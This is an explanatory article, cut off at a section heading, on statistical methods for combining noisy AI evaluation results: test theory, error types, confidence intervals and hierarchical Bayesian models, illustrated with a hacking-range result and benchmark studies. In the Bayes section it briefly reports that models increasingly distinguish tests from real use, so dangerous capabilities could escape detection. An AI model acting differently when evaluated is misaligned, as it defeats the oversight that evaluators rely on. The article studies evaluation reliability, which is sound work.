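# Combining uncertain evidence about AI capabilities and safety from imperfect evaluations

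## What an evaluation measures and how it can be wrong

An evaluation of an AI system tests what the system can do or how it behaves. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. In a red-team test, people or other programs try to provoke harmful behaviour. Researchers also run trials in which some participants use the system and others do not. Auditors examine a system, or the company behind it, more freely. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and governments use them to judge how worried they should be.

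All these evaluation methods give noisy results, some are consistently biased in one direction, and they often disagree. Decision-makers therefore need a way to combine several imperfect results into one estimate, and a realistic idea of how far off that estimate could be. Methods for doing this come from statistics, psychometrics (the study of how to measure mental abilities) and safety engineering. How well they work depends largely on what went wrong in the underlying evaluations, so it helps to examine a single evaluation first.

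### A score and what it stands for

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which gives the results of a hacking test on a simulated company network. The network, Zero Energy, had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models started on a machine connected to it, without login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did not succeed in any of its runs.

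The score is the number that an evaluation returns, here the share of runs completed. The construct is the property that the evaluators want to measure, and the same score can be used as evidence about several constructs. OpenAI's *path to astra* defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability. One way for a model to reach it is to devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing that. A police force might care more about how much extra damage a mediocre criminal could do with the model. AISI did not measure help to a human attacker, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out, so 12 successes out of 12 are only indirect evidence about that construct.

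Inferring the construct from a score requires an evaluation theory, which is the set of assumptions that link the two, including how the score would look if the system were dangerous. For Zero Energy, the theory would be roughly that the simulated network resembles real ones in the respects that matter to an intruder, that the models start where a real intruder would, and that a model asked to break in will succeed if and only if it is able to.

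AISI knew that parts of this were false. No security team responded to the attack, the network had no cloud services or real users, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. AISI had already conceded in April, when writing about earlier and easier simulations, that without active defenders it could not say for sure whether a model could attack well-defended systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against reading the new result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But the result could also understate what models can do. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, and AISI thought that a bigger budget or a human steering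 the model could improve the results.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a second evaluation, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities but did not manage successful attacks on fully hardened targets. On Irregular's smaller tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in network attack simulation and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%, a modest difference between two models that Zero Energy separates completely. Their evasion scores were nearly equal, at 52% and 51%. The two evaluations may well be consistent, since the organisations may mean different things by "hardened", and evasion matters less on a network that nobody is watching. But someone who wants a single judgement about GPT-6 Astra has to work out what each score implies about the construct before averaging the scores.

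Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that benchmark results are inferences, though they look like measurements, because treating a score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what capability is. Evaluators often leave this theory unstated. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states a small one, that a high benchmark score indicates wider ability only if the model learned the concepts behind the questions and did not train on the benchmark's data. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, imagine a coding benchmark whose questions come from a popular tutorial site. Models that saw the site in training do well by recalling solutions, and their scores barely change between runs.

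Even without such a leak, the format of a test can change what it measures. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then asks again with London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane as options. Both questions are about geography, but many people will get only the second right. One remedy, which *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) takes from Wallach and colleagues, is to define a loose concept precisely and then check the test against that definition. The same paper cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks to support the complaint that designers mostly skip this work.

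### Classical test theory and its extension

Psychologists met the problem much earlier, in exams for people. Classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century, splits a score into two parts:

φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the score, θ the true value and ε the error. The theory assumes that ε averages zero over many repetitions and is unrelated to the true value, so the errors of strong candidates are not systematically higher or lower than those of weak ones. If both assumptions hold, the average score over many equivalent tests approaches θ. Jo and Wilson argue that nearly all AI evaluations implicitly use this model, because they report a plain average of right and wrong answers.

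The second assumption fails whenever a test is too easy. In May 2026, two models solved nearly all of the longest tasks in one of AISI's hacking suites, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). A score near 100% can barely rise any further, so the more capable the model, the more the score understates its ability.

The first assumption, that the average error is zero, is less straightforward because it depends on what θ means. Truong and Koyejo define the true value as the average score over imaginary repetitions of the test. This makes the assumption true by definition, but it also means that anything that shifts every repetition the same way becomes part of the "true value". In their example, a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high has no error in this sense. If θ instead stands for the construct itself, such as the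 model's actual skill at breaking into networks, the assumption is a factual claim that may be wrong. Safety decisions need this second meaning, so θ has it from here on.

For AI systems Jo and Wilson think the claim usually is wrong. A student who misreads a question on Monday may read it correctly on Tuesday, whereas a language model that stumbles over a certain layout is liable to keep stumbling over it. They therefore write the score on question i as

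φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

The term s(xᵢ) is the shift caused by the question's phrasing. The term r(h) comes from settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The term g(c) comes from context, such as the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The three dots appear in Jo and Wilson's formula and stand for other influences they do not list. In the Zero Energy test, the models' computing budget would belong under r and the missing security team under g.

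All these shifts stay the same size when evaluators repeat the test in the same way. The phrasing term differs from question to question, so a long test would average it out if each phrasing shifted the score independently of the others. But benchmark designers usually write one phrasing per question, and the same few people or the same software produce them all, so the phrasings share a style and their effects may not cancel. Jo and Wilson's experiments on seven open models concern this term.

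### Three kinds of error

Sampling error arises because evaluators draw only some of the possible questions and record only some of the possible answers. Its typical size, the standard error, shrinks with the square root of the number drawn. If a model would solve half of all possible tasks of some type, its score has a standard error of 5 percentage points on 100 independently drawn tasks and 0.5 percentage points on 10,000.

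Systematic error stays the same however many questions the evaluators draw under the same setup. Suppose an awkward prompt format lowers this model's score by 4 points. Sampling error and systematic error combine as squares, so the typical total error is √(5² + 4²), or about 6.4 points, on 100 tasks and still about 4.0 points on 10,000. The standard error, which most people would report beside the score, falls from 5 points to 0.5. Changing the setup can expose a systematic error. For example, Truong and Koyejo mention that many language models favour certain positions in a multiple-choice list. Shuffling the answers will reveal this bias, but adding more questions of the same kind will not.

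Unmodelled error comes from a source that the evaluation theory does not include, and Zero Energy provides a good example. A misconfigured router let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. This gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. Another thousand runs would not have reduced the error, because they would have gone through the same router. Once AISI knew about the fault, it became an ordinary systematic error. Mathur reports that the next version will test starting positions both outside and inside the network, which should show how much starting inside helps.

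The last two categories overlap, since an unmodelled error is often systematic too. "Systematic" describes how an error behaves when someone repeats the test, and "unmodelled" describes what the evaluators know about it. Unmodelled errors are harder to deal with because nobody designs a check for a fault they have not thought of.

Adding questions or runs to an evaluation reduces only sampling error, and only the part that comes from having too few of whatever was added. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in all 12 independent runs. A model with a true success rate of 75% would do that about 3% of the time, so Astra's success rate on this network is almost certainly high. But all 12 runs used the same network, so they cover only one of the world's hardened company networks.

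### From a result to a probability

Whoever decides on a release usually wants to know how likely it is that the system is dangerous. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the system is dangerous before the result comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how probable the result is if the system is dangerous, divided by how probable it is if the system is acceptable.

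Suppose the evaluators begin with a 10% probability that a system is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9, and their test finds nothing wrong. They believe an acceptable system would always produce this clean result and a dangerous one would produce it one time in ten, so the likelihood ratio is 1/10. The posterior odds are 1 to 90, and the probability of danger falls to 1/91, or about 1.1%. A second clean result with the same ratio would lower it to about 0.1%, provided that dangerous systems that pass the first test are no more likely than other dangerous systems to pass the second.

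The "one time in ten" came from the evaluation theory, and evaluators seldom measure such a figure directly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could escape detection before release. If this led dangerous systems to produce a clean result nine times in ten, the likelihood ratio would be 9/10, and the same result would lower the probability of danger only from 10% to 9.1%.

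### The standard recipe for averaging

When the question is one of degree, such as what share of some class of tasks a model can solve, the textbook method is inverse-variance weighting. Evaluation i gives a score φᵢ with standard error σᵢ, and the combined estimate is

θ̂ = Σ(φᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²), with standard error 1/√Σ(1/σᵢ²)

More precise results get more weight, and halving the standard error quadruples the weight. If one test puts a success rate at 60% with a standard error of 2 points and another puts it at 70% with a standard error of 4, the weights are 4 to 1 and the combined estimate is 62%, with a standard error of 1.8 points. Bayes' rule gives the same answer when the errors are independent and Gaussian (bell curve) and the evaluators start with no preference for any value.

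The scores themselves do not appear in the formula for the combined standard error. Had the second test returned 90%, the estimate would have been 66%, again with a standard error of 1.8, although two such results could hardly both be right. The recipe is only as good as its assumptions, and any of them can fail:

- The evaluations measure the same construct on the same scale, which AISI's share of completed runs and Irregular's task scores do not.
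- Each error averages zero; if every test reads 4 points low, so does the combined estimate, with a smaller standard error to make it look trustworthy.
- The errors are independent, whereas two tests that share questions, graders or prompt formats partly repeat each other's mistakes.
- Each σᵢ is known and covers every source of error, while a standard error worked out from the number of questions covers sampling error alone.
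- The errors are Gaussian, so that a result ten standard errors off practically never occurs, though one broken test environment is enough to produce it.
- The evaluation theory behind each score is right; otherwise the recipe returns a precise answer to some other question.

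## The error in a single score

Inverse-variance weighting relies on the standard error of each score, but many benchmarks do not report one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) notes that SWE-bench, a widely used set of software repair tasks, reports scores without an interval. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for calculating intervals, describes this as general practice in the field. When developers do publish error bars, it matters which sources of error they counted.

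### From marks to a standard error

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a randomly drawn question correctly, and each answer earns a mark of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average mark is then p. A right answer lies 1 − p above the average and a wrong one lies p below it, so the average squared distance from the average, called the variance, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

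The variances of independent draws add up, so the total of n marks has variance np(1 − p). The score is this total divided by n, which divides the variance by n². Taking the square root gives

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Nobody knows p, so evaluators use the observed score instead. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. With the same score on 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points.

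By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws roughly follows a Gaussian distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The usual 95% interval is therefore the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a score of 80%, the interval is 72% to 88% on 100 questions and 79.2% to 80.8% on 10,000.

Miller (2024) adapted these old formulas to language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an imaginary, unlimited pool of similar questions. Under this assumption, a score has a standard error even if the model answered every question in the benchmark, because the evaluator wants to measure the underlying skill rather than performance on those particular questions.

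Miller also splits the error in two. Some of it comes from which questions happened to be in the benchmark, and some from the randomness of the model's answers to them. If x is the model's chance of getting a given question right and σ² is the variance of its mark on that question, then

variance of the score = (variance of x + average σ²)/n

Asking each question K times and averaging the marks divides the second term by K and leaves the first unchanged. In Miller's worked example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the first term 1/12 and the second 1/6. Two answers per question then cut the total variance by a third, and four cut it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two-thirds. With 100 questions, the standard error falls from 5 points to about 3.5 when the model answers each question four times. An evaluator who mistakenly treated those 400 answers as if they came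 from 400 independent questions would report a standard error of 2.5 points.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always give its most probable answer, which removes the randomness in its answers without repeated sampling. In the same example, every question then becomes a certain success or a certain failure. The total variance for a single round of answers stays at 1/4, but all of it now comes from the choice of questions, so repeating the same questions cannot reduce it.

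Some published error bars include only the randomness of a model's answers. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks, bases its intervals on repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. OpenAI similarly resamples attempts for its system cards (the reports it issues with new models) and acknowledges that the resulting intervals can be too narrow. Messing advises readers to treat such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

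### Questions that come in groups

The formula also requires independent draws, and benchmark questions often come in families. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get several of them wrong together. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists have long used:

clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

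Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same group. If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If a model gets all the questions in each group right or all of them wrong, and the groups are equal in size, each group counts as a single observation.

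Miller tried this on Anthropic's own models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, where each passage has only three or four questions, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. Combining results makes the mistake worse, because each result's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its standard error. Using the ordinary figure for DROP would give that test about nine times the weight it deserves.

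Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect directly, by drawing many small tests from a large pool of problems and watching how much the scores varied. The pool was GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each of its school maths templates. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 10 variants from each of 10 templates it was 9.2 points, although the ordinary interval was about as wide as before. That interval should contain the score for the whole pool 95% of the time, and it did so only 51% of the time. (Statisticians call this percentage the interval's coverage.)

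A rule from survey sampling predicts most of this. With m questions per group and a correlation ρ between marks in the same group, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which gives a factor of 2.8 for groups of ten, so the 100 problems gave a score about as precise as 13 independent problems would.

Correcting for groups after the fact is hard when there are few of them. When Qiu recalculated the intervals by resampling whole templates, a method similar to Miller's, coverage on the 10-template tests rose only to 85%. He also drew sets of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. With 20 tasks from each of two projects, the resampled intervals contained the right value 53% of the time. When all 40 tasks came from one project, they never did, because a single project contains no information about how projects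 differ. Qiu got better coverage on these concentrated tests, between 93% and 98%, by estimating ρ beforehand from other data and widening the ordinary interval to match. Still, grouping is not always a serious problem. Tasks from the same software project were only weakly correlated, and drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 points to 9.0.

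### Comparing two models

Many evaluations ask whether one model is better than another, and here the questions' shared difficulty is useful. If both models answer the same questions, an unusually hard set will lower both scores, and much of the bad luck cancels in the difference. Miller therefore recommends subtracting the marks question by question and working out the standard error of the differences. This is equivalent to

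standard error of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the two models' marks. According to Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), r typically lies between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks.

Suppose model A scores 85% and model B 75% on the same 100 questions. If we treat the results as unrelated, the 10-point gap has a standard error of 5.6 and a 95% interval from −1 to 21. If the two models' results are correlated across questions at r = 0.5, the standard error is 4.0 and the interval runs from 2 to 18, so we can conclude from the same scores that A is better. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites later work by Wang in which comparing models question by question made the comparisons several times more powerful.

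Even with pairing, detecting a small difference takes many questions. Miller calculates that an evaluator needs about 969 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points, if r is 0.5 and the answers themselves add no noise. GPQA-Diamond, a popular science benchmark, has 198 questions. With that many questions and one noisy answer to each, a gap must be about 13 points for the evaluator to have the same chance of detecting it. Sampling ten answers per question reduces this to 7.5 points.

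### Small samples and scores near the limits

The ordinary standard error formula fails for GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on the Zero Energy network. With p = 1, the standard error is √(1 × 0/12) = 0, so the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 12 successes don't prove that the model never fails. For a model that solves 19 tasks out of 20, the formula gives an interval from 85% to 105%, which includes impossible success rates.

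In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question maths competition. They also simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions with known true success rates. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval based on the central limit theorem (the CLT of the title) covered the true rate 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Bootstrapping, which estimates the error by resampling the observed marks, failed in much the same way. For example, if every mark is a 1, every resampled mark is also a 1, so the estimated error is zero.

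Bowyer and colleagues discuss several replacements. The Wilson interval keeps the Gaussian approximation but works out the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from the score. It contains every p that satisfies

(score − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p)/n

A model with a true success rate of 90% could easily succeed 12 times out of 12, so 90% stays in the interval even though the score is 100%.

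The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact probabilities. It excludes a value of p only if that value gives a probability below 2.5% to results at least as high as the observed one, or to results at least as low. For 12 successes out of 12, the lower end solves p¹² = 0.025, which gives 73.5%. The interval's coverage is never below 95%, but it is usually wider than necessary.

For a Bayesian interval, the evaluator starts with a prior over p. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first, then after k successes in n attempts the posterior is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), a standard distribution for unknown proportions. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of this posterior.

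| Result | Gaussian | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 100% to 100% | 76% to 100% | 74% to 100% | 75% to 100% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 75% to 100% | 76% to 99% |
| 80 of 100 | 72% to 88% | 71% to 87% | 71% to 87% | 71% to 87% |

Astra's results are therefore compatible with failing about one attempt in four on this network. Likewise, a result of 0 out of 12 is compatible with succeeding about one attempt in four, which matters for tests that look for rare harms and find none.

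In the simulations, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came closest to their nominal coverage, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either. The Bayesian interval requires choosing a prior, so they also simulated models that were mostly good or mostly bad while keeping the uniform prior. Coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the Gaussian method. They do not dispute that the Gaussian interval works for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and spare the evaluator from deciding how many questions are enough for the Gaussian one.

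Grouped questions are harder to handle in small samples. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave intervals with the right coverage, and the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson formulas assume that questions are independent. Only a simple hierarchical Bayesian model, which gave each group its own success rate, did well at every sample size.

### What these intervals leave out

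All of these intervals describe how a score could vary if the evaluator drew new questions or new answers and changed nothing else. Jo and Wilson also varied the wording. They gave seven open models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma families eight tasks, such as finding a rhyming word or judging what caused an event, with several versions of each question. They calculated intervals for accuracy by treating all versions of a question as one group and resampling whole questions, much as Qiu did with templates. They report that relying on a single phrasing can lead to different or even conflicting conclusions about a model's accuracy. Their intervals still hold other things fixed, such as the model's settings and the absence of a long earlier conversation. Messing cites 2024 work by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone changed the same model's accuracy by up to 76 points.

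Newer models seem less sensitive to wording, at least on plain question-and-answer tests. When Messing tried four versions of the instructions for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy only ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks independently, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond under different prompts and temperatures. The test has only 198 questions, so Epoch AI could not distinguish those differences from chance.

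Tests of agents, in which a model works through a task with tools, depend far more on the setup. A program called a scaffold, or harness, gives the model its instructions and tools and feeds the results back to it. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The ordinary standard error on the benchmark's 500 tasks is about 2 points.

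Whether this counts as error depends on what the score is meant to measure. To compare models, an evaluator can run them all in one standard scaffold. Epoch AI suggests using leading commercial products to find out how much a model can do at its best, though these are harder to reproduce and make comparisons less clean. A score from the standard scaffold may be fair for comparing models but far too low as an estimate of what a model can do at its best.

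The company hosting a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosting providers, keeping everything else constant, and found that every model's score varied between providers. Some providers cut answers short or returned empty ones. Others refused requests because of rate limits, and the experiment counted these refusals as wrong answers. One ignored the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed about the same on low, medium and high. The interface used to reach a model can also change its score. The developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the industry's standard one. Epoch AI also found that providers served the recently released GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Evaluators most want to test new models quickly,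 so these faults are most likely when the results matter most.

An evaluator who has tried several setups can estimate how much the setup affects the score and widen the interval to include that variation. Messing did this for Terminal-Bench 2.0, using 22,198 attempts by 17 models in six harnesses. The leaderboard's intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing estimated that a model's score typically shifts by 3.5 points depending on how well a particular harness suits it, and once he included this shift, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Pairing does not remove this variation, because it only cancels effects that the two models share.

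In two other applications, one of them a safety benchmark with responses from models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, Messing found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that allowed for prompts, graders and other choices. He also showed that collecting more data can make an ordinary confidence interval less trustworthy. He simulated an AI grader that uses a single prompt to judge which of two chatbot replies is better. With 100 comparisons, the 95% interval contained the average verdict across several graders and prompts about as often as it should. With 2,000 comparisons, it did so only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around the average verdict from that one grader and prompt.

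The size of such a correction depends on which variations the evaluator includes. In the MMLU experiment, prompt wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. Messing also tried a fifth version of the instructions, which did not tell the model to reply with a letter, and many of the model's answers were cut off before they reached a conclusion. He excluded that version because it changed the answer format, which by his rules made it a different test. If he had kept it and marked the cut-off answers wrong, wording would have accounted for 70% of the variance.

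## Hierarchical models that separate sources of variation

Clustered standard errors correct for grouped questions, and running a model in several scaffolds shows how much the setup matters. A hierarchical model can do both at once, because it uses each answer instead of an average score and has a separate term for each source of variation. AISI and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have both proposed such models for AI evaluations.

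### An equation for one answer

Suppose evaluators give several AI models questions from several domains, such as chemistry and law, under several setups, which might differ in prompt or scaffold. Let p be the probability that a particular AI model answers a particular question correctly under a particular setup. A hierarchical logistic model assumes that

log(p/(1 − p)) = μ + model effect + domain effect + question effect + setup effect

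The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of success, 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%. The constant μ is the overall average. A question effect of −1 means the question is one unit of log-odds harder than average for its domain. The model effect represents a latent ability, an unobserved quantity that affects an AI model's scores on many questions.

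Log-odds can take any value, so the equation never predicts a success rate above 100%. The same setup effect also changes the success rate less when the rate is near 100%. An effect of −0.5 lowers a 50% success rate to 38%, but a 95% rate only to 92%.

Each group of effects has its own Gaussian distribution, centred on zero:

domain effects ~ N(0, σ²_domain), question effects ~ N(0, σ²_question), and so on

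Statisticians call these random effects because they treat the questions in the data as a sample from a larger population, which they don't do for fixed effects. Messing treats questions and prompt wordings as random because a benchmark's designers could easily have chosen others, and AI models and temperatures as fixed because researchers choose them deliberately. An equation with both types of effect is a generalized linear mixed model.

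The equation assumes that a setup helps or harms every AI model equally. Evaluators can relax this assumption by adding an interaction, a separate random effect for each combination of AI model and setup.

### Fitting the equation

Evaluators don't know the effects or their variances, and they commonly estimate them in one of two ways. The maximum-likelihood method starts with trial values for μ and each σ. A program calculates how probable the observed answers would be under those values, averaging over the possible effects according to their Gaussian distributions. It adjusts the trial values until this probability is as high as possible, and then estimates the individual effects.

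The Bayesian method adds a prior for μ and for each σ. A program then draws thousands of combinations of values for all the unknowns, in proportion to their posterior probability. Evaluators run several independent sequences of draws and check that the sequences agree.

A hierarchical model estimates each σ from how much scores vary beyond what sampling error would produce. If scores differ between domains with a standard deviation of 9 points, and sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of 4, then the domains themselves vary with a standard deviation of √(9² − 4²), or about 8 points.

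Maximum likelihood and Bayesian fits usually agree when their assumptions are similar. *Measuring LLM Effectiveness* (Kuhn and Couch, 2025) analysed answers from three AI models to 25 questions about the programming language R, with three runs per question. Maximum likelihood put Claude 4 Sonnet ahead of GPT-4.1 by 0.548 in log-odds, with a p-value of 0.156, which most researchers would call inconclusive. The Bayesian fit put the gap at 0.552 and gave a 92.1% probability that Claude was better. These results express nearly the same evidence, since half the p-value is 0.078 and the Bayesian probability that Claude was not better is 0.079.

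### Partial pooling

Suppose an AI model succeeds about 80% of the time across many domains, but gets only 5 out of 10 questions right in a new one. Taking the new score alone gives 50%. Ignoring the differences between domains gives about 80%. A hierarchical model gives something in between, which statisticians call partial pooling. To a good approximation,

estimate = w × own log-odds + (1 − w) × group log-odds, where w = σ²/(σ² + SE²)

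Here σ is the standard deviation between domains and SE is the standard error of the new domain's log-odds. For n answers with a fraction p correct, SE is 1/√(np(1 − p)). With 5 right out of 10, SE² is 1/2.5, or 0.4. The new domain's log-odds are 0 and the group's are 1.39.

| Result in the new domain | σ between domains | Weight on own result | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0.1 | 2% | 79% |
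| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 of 10 | 2 | 91% | 53% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 0.5 | 98% | 51% |

A poor result on ten questions could easily be bad luck, so the estimate moves most of the way back to the group average of 80% unless domains are known to differ a lot. With a thousand questions, luck has little effect on the result, so the group average hardly changes the estimate.

Pulling a new domain's estimate toward the average of the others makes estimates more accurate on average, provided that the new domain resembles them. But it can also hide an exception that matters for safety. If an AI model solves 10% of hacking tasks in most domains but 5 out of 10 in one, the estimate for that domain is only 21% when σ is 0.5. Evaluators looking for isolated dangerous skills should therefore also report the raw result and run more tasks in that domain.

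How strongly to pool is partly an empirical question. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, used a simpler formula that counts a starting guess as if it were κ observed answers:

estimate = (κ × starting guess + successes)/(κ + n)

They predicted results for 79 pairs of AI system and benchmark after seeing between 0 and 31 answers. Of the values they tried, κ = 2 worked best, which leaves the starting guess only 6% of the weight after 31 answers. Setting κ to 32 raised the average error from 0.200 to 0.229. Always predicting 50% would give an error of 0.250. Basing the starting guess on other benchmarks did no better than starting from 50%. But this was a weak test of pooling, because for 46 of the 79 pairs the method had too little history for the AI system and used an overall average close to 50%.

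A strong prior can also produce a precise answer by itself. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) describes two hypothetical AI models that perform equally on two large tasks, while model B is truly better on a third task with 200 questions. Resampling the questions gave an interval for the average difference that included zero, while a hierarchical model gave one that excluded zero and correctly favoured B. But the hierarchical model's priors carried as much weight as about 4,000 answers per task and already put B at 52.5% and A at 50%, so the example mostly shows that a confident and correct prior helps.

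### HiBayES

AISI's researchers describe their method in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) and provide free software for it. They fitted Bayesian hierarchical models to two datasets and compared the results with those from conventional t-tests, which assess whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain.

The first dataset covered GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two coding benchmarks, MBPP and DS-1000, and two reading benchmarks, BoolQ and RACE-H, which the researchers classed as reasoning. Claude answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated Claude's success rate at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%).

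A plain average over all of Claude's answers would be about 78%, since most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance was about midway between the two domain scores. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that averaging those two scores would give about the same estimate, but they argue that it would not give a reliable standard error. Their interval for overall performance is wide enough to include both domain scores, which is sensible because results from two domains are little evidence of how Claude would do in a third.

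Their case against the conventional methods is weaker for the individual domains. They warn that ordinary standard errors are much narrower than the hierarchical intervals, but a conventional 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. For the coding score, that gives 44% to 50%, almost the same as the hierarchical interval. They also object that a t-test would require padding or discarding data to make the two domains equal in size. That is true of the paired test they chose, but not of the ordinary unpaired test. Their t-tests and hierarchical model also gave similar differences between GPT-4o and Claude on DS-1000 and BoolQ.

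So with thousands of answers, the choice of method made little difference to the individual scores. Luettgau and colleagues make a stronger claim about small samples, that HiBayES gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. They support it with the second dataset, which comes from GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents. Four AI models, including o1 and o3-mini at several levels of reasoning effort, attempted each task about ten times. More reasoning helped o3-mini at every difficulty level, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

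Each task had few attempts, but the dataset contained 11,650 in total, and the estimated benefit of reasoning drew on thousands of them. The experiment therefore does not show what would happen if an entire evaluation had only 15 answers. Testing that would require simulations with known success rates. Bowyer and colleagues ran simulations of this kind, and a simple hierarchical model did well on small sets of grouped questions, which gives the claim some support.

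With very little data, the prior for σ largely determines how much the model pools. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior gave a 95% probability that σ between domains was below about 0.2. Coding and reasoning differed by far more than that, and the data from thousands of answers outweighed the prior. With only ten answers, the estimate would stay close to the group average, as in the first row of the table above. An evaluator with a small sample should therefore try several priors and report how much the estimate changes.

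HiBayES also includes a questionable rule for comparing AI models. If one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's, Luettgau and colleagues conclude that the two perform equally well. But the interval for a model tested on five questions is so wide that it could contain the intervals of many better and worse models. Longjohn and colleagues warn against reading overlapping intervals as evidence of no difference, and recommend calculating an interval for the difference itself. This is easy with a Bayesian fit, because each posterior draw contains a success rate for each model.

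### Fixed questions and the population behind them

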